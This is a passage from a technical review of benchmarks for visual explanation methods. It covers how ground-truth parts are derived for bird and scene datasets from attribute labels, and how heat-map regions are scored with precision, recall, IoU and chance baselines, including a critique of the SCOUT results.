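An explanation benchmark should use the network whose decisions need explaining, which is usually the one that classifies best. Choosing an earlier version because its heat maps fit the boxes means testing a different model, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. With settings chosen for localization, one of Choe and colleagues' CAM networks identified the correct species in only 50.1% of the CUB test images, compared with 75.9% for the same architecture trained with Hide-and-Seek. A team can reasonably use labels to tune settings of the explanation method, such as how strongly to smooth a map, but it should settle on the classifier first.

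Publishing a protocol hasn't stopped researchers from tuning on the test set either. Murtaza and colleagues report that the public code for SAT, from 2023, still does this.

### Whether a ranking on birds carries over

A field without strong labels has to rely on rankings from fields that have them. The localization results allow a rough check, because the same methods ran on both CUB and ImageNet. Here is how the eight methods in Murtaza and colleagues compare when human-drawn boxes guide the tuning:

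| Method | Correct boxes on CUB (%) | Rank | Correct boxes on ImageNet (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 92.1 | 1 | 70.1 | 1 |
| SCM | 91.6 | 2 | 61.8 | 7 |
| TS-CAM | 90.2 | 3 | 66.8 | 2 |
| ADL | 76.6 | 4 | 65.1 | 3 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 75.9 | 5 | 63.8 | 5 |
| ACoL | 74.6 | 6 | 62.9 | 6 |
| CAM | 70.4 | 7 | 64.1 | 4 |
| NL-CCAM | 65.6 | 8 | 60.6 | 8 |

The best and worst methods are the same on both datasets, and the two rankings agree on 21 of the 28 pairs of methods. However, SCM drops from second place on birds to seventh on ImageNet. A team that chose SCM for its bird results would have a method that scores 21 points higher than CAM on birds but two points lower on ImageNet.

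The rankings in Choe and colleagues transfer even less well between datasets. ADL had the largest gain over CAM on CUB but tied for the largest loss on ImageNet, while CutMix did slightly worse than CAM on CUB and slightly better on the other two datasets. Most of these differences are under two points, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

Rankings of settings were more stable within a dataset. Choe and colleagues compared the rankings on the tuning and test sets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average for each method was above 0.9. The new bird photographs therefore worked well for tuning a method for use on other bird photographs, a much easier transfer than from birds to X-rays.

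These rankings are for finding whole objects, and rankings for finding the right part could behave differently. The little evidence from deliberative explanations is mixed. Wang and Vasconcelos found that the same difficulty score did best on both birds (CUB-200-2011) and scenes (ADE20K). But heat maps that also took the curvature of the class score into account were better on birds and not significantly different on scenes. Of the three networks, ResNet50 had clearly the most accurate explanations on birds, but all three were about equal on scenes.

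Large differences between methods therefore seem more likely to carry over than small ones, but SCM shows that even a 21-point lead can disappear. A team in a new field would learn more by labelling a few dozen of its own images than by consulting another bird benchmark.

### Making strong labels cheaper

Researchers can save work by labelling a fraction of the images and having a program copy the labels to the rest. Rathore and Tadepalli, who labelled parts on 15% of the images in CUB-200-2011, did the same for Stanford Cars, a dataset of 16,185 photographs of 196 types of car. Their program cuts each unlabelled photograph into small patches of similar pixels and finds the most similar labelled photograph. It matches the centre of each patch to a point in the labelled photograph and copies the part name from that point. To match points, it compares the internal features of a trained network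 at several layers and favours pairs that fit a consistent shift between the two images.

The average accuracy of 84.28% is the share of patches that received the right name on PartImageNet. Accuracy could be higher or lower on CUB and Stanford Cars, where the copied labels were needed. It also varies by class. Of the six classes that Rathore and Tadepalli list, sports cars had the highest accuracy, at 95.0%, and Walker hounds the lowest, at 84.1%. Five of the six are above the average for all 158 classes, so some of the others must be below it.

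Copied part labels can also share the errors of a network under test, as automatic attribute labels can, and so favour that network.

A program can also produce the labels without new human work. Choe and colleagues needed masks for their 1,000 new bird photographs, so they used a segmentation model already trained on 3,362 birds from the labelled dataset MS-COCO. They checked it against human masks on the CUB test images, where it scored 89.0 out of 100 on a measure that summarises precision and recall over pixels. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but the masks cover whole birds and can't distinguish a crown from a throat. They used the machine-made masks only for tuning and human masks for the test.

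Murtaza and colleagues replaced all the human-drawn boxes in the tuning set. They generated candidate boxes with three existing programs and used a classifier trained on class labels to pick the box most likely to contain the object. The first program, Selective Search, groups similar neighbouring pixels and needs no training. The second, a region proposal network (RPN), had learned from boxes in other datasets. The third used CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, to produce a heat map for the class name and drew a box around the highlighted area.

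The table gives the average IoU of these boxes with human-drawn ones on the CUB tuning set, and CAM's test score after tuning with each kind of box.

| Boxes used for tuning | IoU with human boxes (%) | CAM score, boxes choose the model only | CAM score, boxes choose the model and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-drawn | 100 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| RPN | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP | 68.8 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
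| Selective Search | 40.0 | 61.2 | 22.8 |

Boxes from RPN and CLIP were almost as good as human ones for tuning, even though they fit the birds only moderately well. A box that is somewhat too large can still be used to tell which model is better. Choosing a threshold depends more on the size of the box, and the score fell sharply with the crude boxes from Selective Search. RPN's success depends on strong labels that people had drawn for other datasets, so this approach is most promising for objects that resemble the ones in those datasets.

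Machine-made labels are safest in the tuning set, because some label errors that would spoil a test are acceptable in tuning. If a team can't afford human labels for a whole test set, it can have people label a random sample of the test images and report how often the machine-made labels are wrong for each part. The average error rate isn't enough, because errors that are concentrated in one part, or that one of the tested methods also makes, can change which method scores best.

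## Deriving ground truth from part and attribute labels

CUB-200-2011 has a point on every visible beak and labels for its shape and colour, but it doesn't list the parts that distinguish a Cardinal from a Summer Tanager. An evaluator has to derive that list for each pair of species before scoring anything. Wang and Vasconcelos derive it with a formula they introduced for deliberative explanations at NeurIPS in 2019, adapted to counterfactual explanations in 2020 and extended to ordinary heat maps in 2023. In all three versions, a part is ambiguous between two classes if it looks similar in both and discriminates between them if it looks different.

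### From attribute labels to a list of parts

The procedure first describes each part of each species by how often it has each attribute value. Suppose workers called a species' bill "hooked" in 48 of its 60 photographs, "cone" in six and "needle" in six. Its bill shape then has the distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A distribution is more useful than a single typical value because males, females and young birds of the same species can look different.

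The next step is to compare the distributions of two species, *a* and *b*. Wang and Vasconcelos use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = Σ<sub>v</sub> *a*(*v*) ln [*a*(*v*) / *b*(*v*)]

Here *a*(*v*) is the share of species *a* with attribute value *v*. The formula averages the logarithm of how many times more common each value is in *a* than in *b*, giving more weight to values common in *a*. The result is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the values common in *a* become rarer in *b*.

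KL(*a* ‖ *b*) and KL(*b* ‖ *a*) usually differ, so the procedure adds them and converts the sum into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = exp(−[KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*)])

Here is an invented example with two species, A and B:

| Attribute | Species A | Species B | KL(A ‖ B) | KL(B ‖ A) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill shape (hooked, cone, needle) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.456 | 1.456 | 0.05 |
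| Breast colour (yellow, buff, white) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.95 |

A hooked bill is eight times as common in A as in B, and a cone-shaped bill is eight times as common in B as in A. Since ln 8 is about 2.08, KL(A ‖ B) is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.1 × 2.08 + 0.1 × 0, or about 1.46. KL(B ‖ A) is the same, so the two sum to about 2.91, and exp(−2.91) is about 0.05. The bill therefore discriminates between the species. The breast colours are nearly the same in both species, so the breast is ambiguous.

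Finally, a program computes how similar each part is between every pair of species. The 200 species form 19,900 pairs, so with 15 parts there are 298,500 triplets, each made up of one part and two species. The program ranks the triplets by similarity. The most similar 20%, or 59,700, become the ground truth for deliberative explanations, and the other 238,800 become the ground truth for counterfactual ones.

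In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos print the exponent without the minus sign, so their value measures dissimilarity, and they keep the largest 80%. This produces the same list, since removing the minus sign only reverses the ranking.

To score an explanation, the evaluator looks up the two classes it compares and finds the parts listed for that pair in the photograph. A Laysan Albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black in a Sooty Albatross, so the throat and bill are correct answers to "why a Laysan and not a Sooty?" California and Herring Gulls both have white bellies and buff legs, so the belly and legs are the correct parts for a method to mark as ambiguous between them, even if the photograph shows a Glaucous Gull that shares these features.

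For a counterfactual explanation, the first class is the classifier's prediction, which may be wrong. If a network mistakes a Summer Tanager for a Cardinal and the user asks why the bird isn't a Pine Grosbeak, the correct parts are those that separate Cardinals from Pine Grosbeaks, but the points lie on a tanager. This is reasonable in principle because the explanation concerns the prediction, not the bird. However, the features that make those parts distinctive of a Cardinal may not be in the picture.

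### The version for scenes

ADE20K has no attributes such as bill shape, so instead of using the formula, Wang and Vasconcelos compare how often each object appears in photographs of the two scene classes.

For deliberative explanations, the ambiguity of an object is the mean of its frequencies in the two scene classes. Only frequencies above 0.3 count, and the ground truth is the top 1% of triplets instead of the top 20%, because most objects are rare or absent in most scenes. With 1,000 scene classes and 150 kinds of object, there are about 75 million triplets, so 1% would average 1.5 objects per pair of scene classes.

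The rule for counterfactual explanations is simpler. An object is correct if it appears at least once in class *a* and never in class *b*. This table applies both rules to an invented set of 16 bedrooms and 16 living rooms, assuming that an object must pass the 0.3 limit in both classes to count as ambiguous:

| Object | Bedrooms | Living rooms | Mean frequency | Candidate for ambiguity | Correct for "why a bedroom and not a living room?" |
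|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Window | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| Lamp | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Bed | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0.50 | No | No |
| Wardrobe | 6 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| Fan | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.03 | No | Yes |

The bed is the best evidence for a bedroom, but a single living room with a bed removes the bed from the list of correct answers. The fan stays on the list because of one photograph. Requiring a minimum difference between the two frequencies would be better than requiring one of them to be exactly zero.

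The mean also doesn't really measure similarity. The bed and the lamp both have a mean of 0.50, although the bed's frequencies are almost as far apart as they can be. The 0.3 limit removes the worst of these cases, but the ranking still favours objects that are common everywhere. One published example of an ambiguity between a bedroom and a living room lists the wall, floor, ceiling and window as the shared parts. Both rooms certainly contain these objects, but it's doubtful that they make the rooms hard to tell apart.

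An object that appears in none of the photographs of class *b* may still occur in other scenes of that class. With about 16 photographs per class, an object that appears in 10% of the class's scenes has a 19% chance of appearing in none of the photographs, and one that appears in 5% of scenes has a 44% chance. If an object appears in none of 16 photographs, its true frequency could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. A team would need about 59 photographs per class to be equally confident that the frequency is below 5%.

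Bird parts don't have this problem, since every species has a beak. Every bird part is also either ambiguous or discriminating for a given pair of species, while most objects in ADE20K are neither for a given pair of scenes.

### Several classes and ordinary heat maps

A region can be ambiguous between more than two classes, and a user may want to rule out several alternatives at once. The 2023 paper extends the ground truth to both cases.

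For an ambiguity among three bird species, the similarity of a part is the lowest of its three pairwise similarities. If the crowns of species A and B have a similarity of 0.9, those of B and C 0.8, and those of A and C 0.3, the crown scores 0.3 for the group. This rule is sensible because a viewer who can tell A from C by the crown isn't confused among all three.

The program then ranks the groups and again keeps the top 20%. This makes the standard more lenient, because the lowest of three similarities tends to be smaller than a single similarity, which lowers the cut-off. If the three similarities were independent, 58% of pairs would exceed the new cut-off. They aren't independent, so the real change is probably smaller, but more parts will count as correct when the species are all alike.

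Wang and Vasconcelos were surprised to find higher precision with three classes than with two. They suggest that the three species in these explanations are very similar and that combining three heat maps reduces the chance of missing a shared attribute. The lower cut-off could also explain some of the increase.

When there are several counter-classes, a part is correct only if it separates the predicted class from all of them. Suppose the beak, crown and throat separate a Cardinal from one species, and the beak and wings separate it from another. Then the beak is the only correct part.

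Ground truth is harder to derive for ordinary heat maps because they have no counter-class. An ideal ground truth for "Cardinal" would contain parts with attributes that no other species has, but among 200 species such parts often don't exist. The 2023 procedure instead draws *L* other species at random and keeps the parts that separate the Cardinal from all of them.

The result depends heavily on *L*. On average, a part discriminates in 80% of pairs. If these outcomes were independent, 12 of the 15 parts would remain with one random species, about five with five species, and fewer than two with ten. With 20, most draws would leave none. A heat map could therefore receive very different scores for the same photograph, depending on *L* and on which species the program drew. To make scores comparable, teams should publish the drawn species as well as *L*.

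This ground truth may also score ordinary heat maps unfairly. A heat map for "Cardinal" shows what supports that class, and it may correctly include features that Cardinals share with other birds, but this ground truth counts those features as wrong. It is a useful test of whether an ordinary heat map can serve as a counterfactual explanation, but a low score doesn't mean that the map fails to show what supports the class.

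### Where the formula can mislead

The formula can give too low a similarity when a value occurs in one species but never in the other. Suppose workers recorded a solid breast pattern in all 60 photographs of one species, and in 59 of 60 for another, with a striped pattern in the remaining photograph. KL divergence then involves dividing 1/60 by zero, so it is infinite and the similarity is 0, the lowest possible score, even though workers recorded the same pattern in 119 of the 120 photographs. Zeros like this are common when an attribute has as many as 15 options.

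The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small positive number, but the similarity depends on the number chosen. If there are three possible patterns, adding one to every count gives a similarity of 0.99 in this example. Replacing the zeros with 10<sup>−10</sup> gives about 0.73. The published formula has no smoothing term, so two teams could follow it correctly and still rank the same parts differently.

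Most parts also have several attributes, such as colour and pattern. The 2019 version averages the similarities over them, which can hide an important difference. If two species' bills have a similarity of 0.05 in shape and 0.95 in colour, the average is 0.5, though a birdwatcher could easily tell the species apart by bill shape. Averaging the divergences before applying the exponential gives 0.23 instead of 0.5. Each further attribute that the bills share raises the average. For finding discriminating parts, the lowest similarity among the attributes would be a better measure, since one clear difference is enough to tell two species apart.

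KL divergence also treats attribute values as unrelated, so "red" is as different from "rufous" as it is from "blue". If workers tend to label one species' belly "red" and the other's "rufous", the divergence can be large even though the two bellies are almost the same colour.

The procedure leaves out any difference between species that isn't tied to a marked part. Overall size, for example, is left out even though it helps to distinguish a raven from a crow. In the supplement to a later paper, Vandenhende and colleagues keep only the 77 attributes that refer to parts with marked points.

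#### The 20/80 cut

Wang and Vasconcelos keep 80% of the triplets for counterfactual explanations because most parts differ between most species. This is a good reason to choose a large share, but not to choose 80% over 70% or 90%. The cut also puts every part in one group or the other, so two parts with similarities of 0.41 and 0.40 could be separated even though neither is clearly ambiguous or clearly different. Leaving out the parts near the cut would avoid this but make the benchmark smaller.

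The cut applies to all pairs of species together. The average pair has three ambiguous parts and 12 discriminating ones, but individual pairs can be far from the average. People most need an explanation for very similar species, such as two sparrows, but all 15 parts of such a pair might be ambiguous. There would then be no correct answer to how the two species differ, so any region would have a precision of 0 and recall would be undefined.

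At the other extreme, a gull and a hummingbird may differ in every part, so any region on the bird is correct. For a pair chosen at random, a random part is correct about 80% of the time, so a precision of 0.8 is no better than chance. For ambiguity, a random part is correct 20% of the time, which matches the roughly 20% precision that the 2019 paper reports for random regions.

The choice of counter-class therefore affects how hard the test is. Wang and Vasconcelos use a random species to imitate a beginner's question, and the prediction of AlexNet, a smaller and weaker network, to imitate an expert's. AlexNet's prediction is more informative because it tends to be a similar species.

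*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues) chooses the species that its classifier most often confuses with the bird's class. Choosing the species with the most similar attributes often gives the same pairs, so a team can find difficult pairs without attribute labels.

#### One list for every photograph of a species

The distributions describe species, so every photograph with the same pair of classes has the same list of correct parts, even if the bird is unusual. For an experiment on teaching people to recognise birds, Wang and Vasconcelos chose the Hooded Warbler and the Kentucky Warbler because both species vary a lot. Male Hooded Warblers have a black throat, while many females have a yellow one, much like a Kentucky Warbler's.

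Suppose half of Hooded Warbler photographs show a black throat and half a yellow one, while the throat is labelled black in 2% of Kentucky Warbler photographs and yellow in 98%. The similarity is about 0.15, so the throat probably counts as discriminating. This is right for a male Hooded Warbler, but a yellow-throated female's throat looks the same as a Kentucky Warbler's. For her, scoring against the list gives a higher score to a map that highlights the throat and may give a lower one to a map that highlights whatever the network used.

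Hidden parts cause a different error. If the crown separates two species but a leaf covers it, the crown remains on the list of correct parts. The photograph has no point for the crown, so no region can contain it. A program that counts every listed part therefore has a maximum recall below 1. A bird in profile typically hides one eye, one wing and one leg. If all three are among 12 correct parts, a perfect explanation has a recall of 9/12, or 0.75.

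This is easy to fix, since CUB-200-2011 records which parts are visible. The evaluator can remove the hidden ones before scoring and set aside any photograph with no correct part left. Setting those photographs aside is worthwhile because some explanations fail when the correct parts aren't visible. In two of the three failures that Vandenhende and colleagues illustrate, the bird's distinguishing parts were outside the picture.

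Birds that look unusual for their species are harder to handle. An evaluator could keep a part only if its attribute label in that photograph matches what is typical of the species, but labels for individual photographs are often unreliable. Separate classes for males and females, as in NABirds, would solve much of the problem, but NABirds has no attribute labels.

### Doing without attributes

A much simpler option is to ignore the differences between species. Vandenhende and colleagues count a region as good if it contains the marked point of any part, and treat this as a stand-in for whether the region explains the difference between the classes. The method needs no distributions, smoothing or cut-off, and works on datasets without attributes. They also used it for dogs and bird photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife. The iNaturalist photographs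 had no part points, so they paid annotators to mark 2,060 of them.

The drawback is that the measure accepts a region on any part of the bird. If two species differ only in the head, a region on the leg still counts as correct, so the measure mainly detects regions that miss the bird.

Even this simple method requires all the classes to have the same parts. Vandenhende and colleagues found that iNaturalist's fungi have no identifiable parts, and that the species within each of its plant, insect and mammal groups vary too much to share one list of parts. The attribute formula has the same limit, since it can only compare parts that both classes have.

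### Outlining the features that experts use

The most direct alternative is to look up how experts tell the species apart. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) found that the part and attribute labels in CUB-200-2011 are not enough to distinguish very similar species, such as the Bohemian and Cedar Waxwings. They chose five species that people often misidentify: these two waxwings and the Song, White-crowned and White-throated Sparrows.

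Each species has two to four distinguishing features, taken from All About Birds, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide. The features include the white stripes on a Bohemian Waxwing's wings, a Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly and the whitish moustache stripe of a Song Sparrow. The labels in CUB-200-2011 fit some of these features quite well, such as the yellow belly, but they include no point for a moustache stripe, and a point on a wing can't show which stripes matter.

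An experienced annotator then outlined every visible feature in 60 photographs of each species, 300 in all, with instructions not to guess if a feature wasn't clearly visible. Kondapaneni and colleagues reviewed every image, asked for corrections, and approved the outlines before running any explanation method. This order prevents anyone from adjusting the outlines to suit a method.

These outlines avoid several problems of the formula. They cover only features visible in the photograph, have an area rather than just a point, and don't depend on a cut-off or smoothing.

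The work was also cheap, with the annotator receiving a flat fee of $125, or about 42 cents per photograph. At the same rate, outlining all 5,794 test images of CUB-200-2011 would cost about $2,400. That excludes the time needed to choose features for 200 species and check the outlines, which would probably be the larger expense. Still, the rate suggests a team can afford outlines for a few dozen difficult species.

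But expert features aren't a complete list of correct answers. The method that Kondapaneni and colleagues tested also highlighted the wings of White-throated Sparrows. The researchers hadn't outlined the wings, yet the same guide describes their white bars. A benchmark that counts everything outside the outlines as wrong would penalise the method for highlighting a region that an expert would accept.

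The labeled features can also be larger or smaller than the ones a network uses. Kondapaneni and colleagues outlined the two white wing stripes of the Bohemian Waxwing as one feature, but their method found each stripe separately. For the White-crowned Sparrow, it combined the orange beak and the striped crown, which they had outlined as two features. Either mismatch lowers the IoU, even when the explanation highlights all the right pixels.

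The list of features also doesn't change with the counter-class, because each feature belongs to a species and not to a pair of species. The black stripes on a White-throated Sparrow's head help distinguish it from a waxwing, but they help less with a White-crowned Sparrow, which has them too. With one annotator, there is also no record of how much people would disagree about an outline, whereas CUB-200-2011 has five clicks for each point.

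A practical compromise is to use the formula for all pairs and check its results against a field guide for the pairs that the classifier confuses most. If the guide lists the bill as a distinguishing feature but the formula marks it as ambiguous, the evaluator can correct that entry and publish the change. If two species differ only in a detail smaller than any labelled part, the evaluator needs to draw a new outline around that detail.

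## Scoring highlighted regions against points and masks

The ground truth for a photograph is a list of parts, while a heat map is a grid of numbers, so a program has to turn the map into a region before it can compare the two. The evaluator has to choose the region's size, which can change a score more than switching explanation methods can.

### From a heat map to a score

VGG16, an older network used in most of these experiments, produces a heat map of 14 × 14 cells, and ResNet-50 produces one of 7 × 7. The program enlarges each map to the photograph's size before applying the threshold.

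A fixed threshold produces regions of very different sizes, because some maps have a few high values and others have many. Wang and Vasconcelos (NeurIPS 2019) avoid this by setting the threshold separately for each image, so that the region covers a chosen share of the image. On VGG16's grid, a region covering 10% of the image consists of the 20 highest-scoring cells.

If the dataset marks parts with points, the program then counts the points inside the region. Suppose 12 parts of a bird are visible and six of them are correct. A region that contains three parts, two of them correct, has a precision of 2/3, or 0.67, and a recall of 2/6, or 0.33. Lowering the threshold enlarges the region and gives a new pair of numbers. Here is an invented sweep for this bird:

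| Share of image covered | Parts in region | Correct parts in region | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 40% (whole bird) | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All five rows come from the same heat map. If one team reported the 5% row and another the 20% row, the first team's method would look more precise even if the two methods were identical. A fair comparison uses regions of the same size or measures each method's precision at the same recall.

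Anyone recomputing precision in *SCOUT* should divide by the number of parts in the region, as the 2019 and 2023 papers do. Dividing by the number of correct parts would make precision equal to recall, but *SCOUT* reports different values for the two, such as a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.05.

For masks, the program computes IoU instead, and the definition changed between papers. In 2019, Wang and Vasconcelos compared the region with the one correct object it overlaps most, and in 2023 they compared it with all the correct objects together. Suppose a 600-pixel region covers 500 pixels of a 1,000-pixel bed and misses a 400-pixel lamp that is also correct. The 2019 rule gives 500/1,100, or 0.45, and the 2023 rule gives 500/1,500, or 0.33, so scores computed under the two rules aren't comparable.

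### What a random region would score

The last row of the table also gives the chance level of precision for this photograph. If a region contained visible parts chosen at random, half of them would be correct on average, whatever the region's size. An evaluator can therefore estimate the chance level from the labels alone, by scoring a region that covers the whole bird.

This estimate is rough because regions don't cover parts independently. A patch on the head can contain several points, and the head may be more or less distinctive than the rest of the bird. A better baseline is the average score of many regions of the same size placed at random on the bird.

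Chance recall depends on the region's size. A region covering 2% of the image, placed at random, contains any given point about 2% of the time, so its average recall is about 0.02. If the region always lands on the bird and the bird fills a quarter of the image, average recall rises to about 0.08.

A precision *P* is easier to interpret after subtracting the chance level *c*:

corrected precision = (*P* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

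The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect raw score. A precision of 0.6 gives a corrected score of 0.5 if chance is 0.2, but 0 if chance is 0.6.

### Results for ambiguous regions

The 2019 experiments tested deliberative explanations on the 100 hardest test images in each dataset, considering only the network's five most likely classes for each image. They mainly compared three difficulty scores.

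Hesitancy is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over all *C* classes:

entropy score = −(1/ln *C*) Σ<sub>y</sub> *f*<sub>y</sub> ln *f*<sub>y</sub>

Here *f*<sub>y</sub> is the probability of class *y*. The score is 0 if the network assigns all the probability to one class and 1 if it assigns every class the same probability. The third measure, hardness, comes from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict how difficult each image is.

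On birds, all three had a precision of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with VGG16, well above the 0.2 for random regions, and hardness did best.

The real advantage over chance may be smaller, because the 20% applies to random pairs of species. The method's pairs come from the network's top five predictions for a difficult photograph, so they are probably much more alike than average. If half the parts of two similar sparrows count as ambiguous, a random region on the bird has a precision of about 0.5 for that pair. A fair baseline would keep the method's pairs of species and randomise only the region.

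On ADE20K, the average IoU was 23.80% with the hardness predictor and 20.73% with entropy. The average covers five region sizes, from 10% to 50% of the image. This table shows three of them, along with a version that used no difficulty score:

| Difficulty score | IoU at 10% of image | IoU at 30% | IoU at 50% | Average of five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness predictor | 8.6 | 24.1 | 38.3 | 23.8 |
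| None | 8.5 | 23.7 | 37.4 | 23.3 |
| Hesitancy | 8.3 | 22.3 | 34.3 | 21.8 |
| Entropy | 8.2 | 21.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 |

Using entropy or hesitancy as the difficulty score did worse than using no score. The hardness predictor beat no score by only half a point, less than the variation of about 0.8 points between repeated runs without a score. So the experiment gives good evidence against using the classifier's confidence to find ambiguous regions, but on scenes it gives little evidence that a separate predictor helps. The 2023 paper reached a similar result for deliberative explanations, where only the separate predictor improved on the version without a score.

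Region size matters far more than any of these choices. Going from 10% to 50% of the image more than quadruples the IoU, while the best and worst difficulty scores differ by about three points on average. The NeurIPS paper takes the rise in IoU as a sign that the regions cover ambiguous areas but outline them imperfectly. Random regions would show a rise too. If an object fills a share *m* of the image and a random region covers a share *s*, they overlap on about *sm* of the image, so

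chance IoU ≈ *sm* / (*s* + *m* − *sm*)

For an object that fills 40% of the image, this gives 8.7%, 20.7% and 28.6% at the three sizes in the table. For one that fills 60%, it gives 9.4%, 25.0% and 37.5%, about the same as the hardness predictor's scores. Few objects are that large, but walls, floors and buildings can be, and these are common in the ground truth for ambiguous scenes. Without scores for random regions on the same photographs, it is hard to tell how much of the 23.80% is due to the method.

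A user also needs to know which of several highlighted regions to trust. Wang and Vasconcelos define the strength of a region as the average heat inside it, and report that strength has a strong positive correlation with precision on bird photographs. Measuring strength requires no labels, so a practitioner without part labels could show only the strongest regions. The correlation may not hold for other kinds of images.

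### Checking that two regions show the same part

If a counterfactual explanation highlights a Cardinal's beak and a Summer Tanager's tail, the viewer learns little about how the species differ, even if both parts are on the list of correct answers.

Part IoU measures how closely the regions match by dividing the number of parts that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. If the Cardinal's region contains the beak, crown and forehead and the tanager's contains the beak, crown and throat, they share two of four parts, so the part IoU is 0.5.

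Part IoU measures only whether the two regions show the same parts. Two regions that both show the legs have a part IoU of 1 even if the species have identical legs, so precision and recall are needed too. Part IoU also depends on pose, since a throat hidden in the second photograph can't match one visible in the first.

Like mask IoU, this score tends to rise with region size, and two regions that each cover a whole bird match almost perfectly. Wang and Vasconcelos therefore compare methods only on regions of equal size. They also keep the two regions of a pair equal, which works if the birds are about the same size in both photographs. If one bird is much closer to the camera, a patch that covers only its crown may be the same size as a patch that covers the other bird's entire head.

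In *SCOUT*, part IoU was below 0.2 for small regions and rose to 0.5 when regions covered 10% of the image with VGG16, or 20% with ResNet-50. Wang and Vasconcelos take this to mean that the two regions then match in content. However, the points are crowded on the head, which makes 0.5 easier to reach. If two regions each contain four of the six head points, chosen at random, their average part IoU is 0.52. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean only that both regions are on the head.

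A simpler measure is the share of patch pairs in which both patches contain the same part. It suits methods that swap small patches between photographs, such as those in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* by Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) and later work by Vandenhende and colleagues. It is a yes-or-no version of part IoU and works well when a patch has room for only one point. Like the share of patches that contain any part point, it ignores attributes, so a method can score perfectly by matching the beaks of two species even when their beaks are the same.

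### SCOUT against exhaustive search

Goyal and colleagues search a photograph of the counter-class for a patch that moves the network's prediction towards that class when it replaces a patch of the original. Their program tries every pair of patches, which makes 196 × 196 = 38,416 combinations on VGG16's grid if each patch is one cell. *SCOUT* multiplies three heat maps instead, without a search.

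On the same graphics card, *SCOUT* explained 26.51 images per second with VGG16, against 0.02 for exhaustive search, and 78.54 with ResNet-50, against 1.13. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the size of the region, so Wang and Vasconcelos limited both methods to a single cell, about 0.5% of the image for VGG16 and 2% for ResNet-50. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these cells are squares 16 and 32 pixels wide.

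They also gave *SCOUT* a confidence score from the classifier itself instead of the separate predictor that had worked best, so that neither method would have a larger model. These are the results on CUB-200-2011, with exhaustive search first and *SCOUT* second in each cell:

| Network | Counter-class | Precision | Recall | Part IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Random | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
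| VGG16 | Similar | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Similar | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

*SCOUT* had the higher precision in all four comparisons. Most of the differences are larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.01 or 0.02 for precision. But a precision of 0.84 is probably much less impressive than it sounds.

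Because the ground truth contains 80% of all triplets, chance precision should be near 0.8 for random counter-classes, though this figure is inferred rather than measured. If it is right, the corrected precision for VGG16 is 0.2 for *SCOUT*, slightly better than a random patch, and −0.2 for exhaustive search, slightly worse than one.

The results for similar counter-classes fit this explanation. Similar species differ in fewer parts, so chance precision must be lower. In the table, precision falls by 0.20 or 0.21 for both methods on both networks. If precision mostly depends on the share of correct parts on the bird, it should fall by about the same amount in all four cases. Chance precision would then be around 0.6 for the similar pairs, again close to the reported scores.

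The recall figures also imply that a patch containing no part at all, such as one on the sky, doesn't lower a method's precision. No photograph has more than 15 correct parts, so a recall of 0.02 means that the patches from exhaustive search contained at most about 0.3 correct parts on average, and roughly 70% or more of them must have contained none. If each of those had counted as a precision of 0, the average could not have been much above 0.3, yet the reported precision is 0.76. The calculation must therefore either leave out patches that contain no part or add up the counts over all photographs before dividing.

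Recall counts those misses, so it is probably the better measure for such small regions. With random counter-classes, *SCOUT* found two and a half times as many correct parts as exhaustive search on VGG16 and three times as many on ResNet-50. If the bird fills a quarter of the image, a random patch on it would have a recall of about 0.02 with VGG16 and 0.08 with ResNet-50. *SCOUT* scored 0.05 with VGG16, clearly better than chance, and 0.09 with ResNet-50, barely better than chance.

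With similar counter-classes on ResNet-50, *SCOUT*'s recall of 0.16 is twice that estimate, which is a reason to think the method finds distinguishing parts. Similar counter-classes are also the most useful case for a person learning to tell birds apart. Some of the advantage could still come from a tendency to highlight the head, where one patch can contain several points.

In the 2023 paper, maps from trained networks always scored higher than maps from networks with random weights, which is further evidence that the heat maps carry real information. The difference was larger for counterfactual explanations than for deliberative ones. However, a network with random weights is a different baseline from a random patch on the bird, because the network's map may highlight the background.

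A team repeating the comparison should add random patches on the bird, report how many regions contain no part, and use regions of at least 5–10% of the image. Exhaustive search may be too slow for the larger regions, but any method based on heat maps can produce them.

### Which heat map works best

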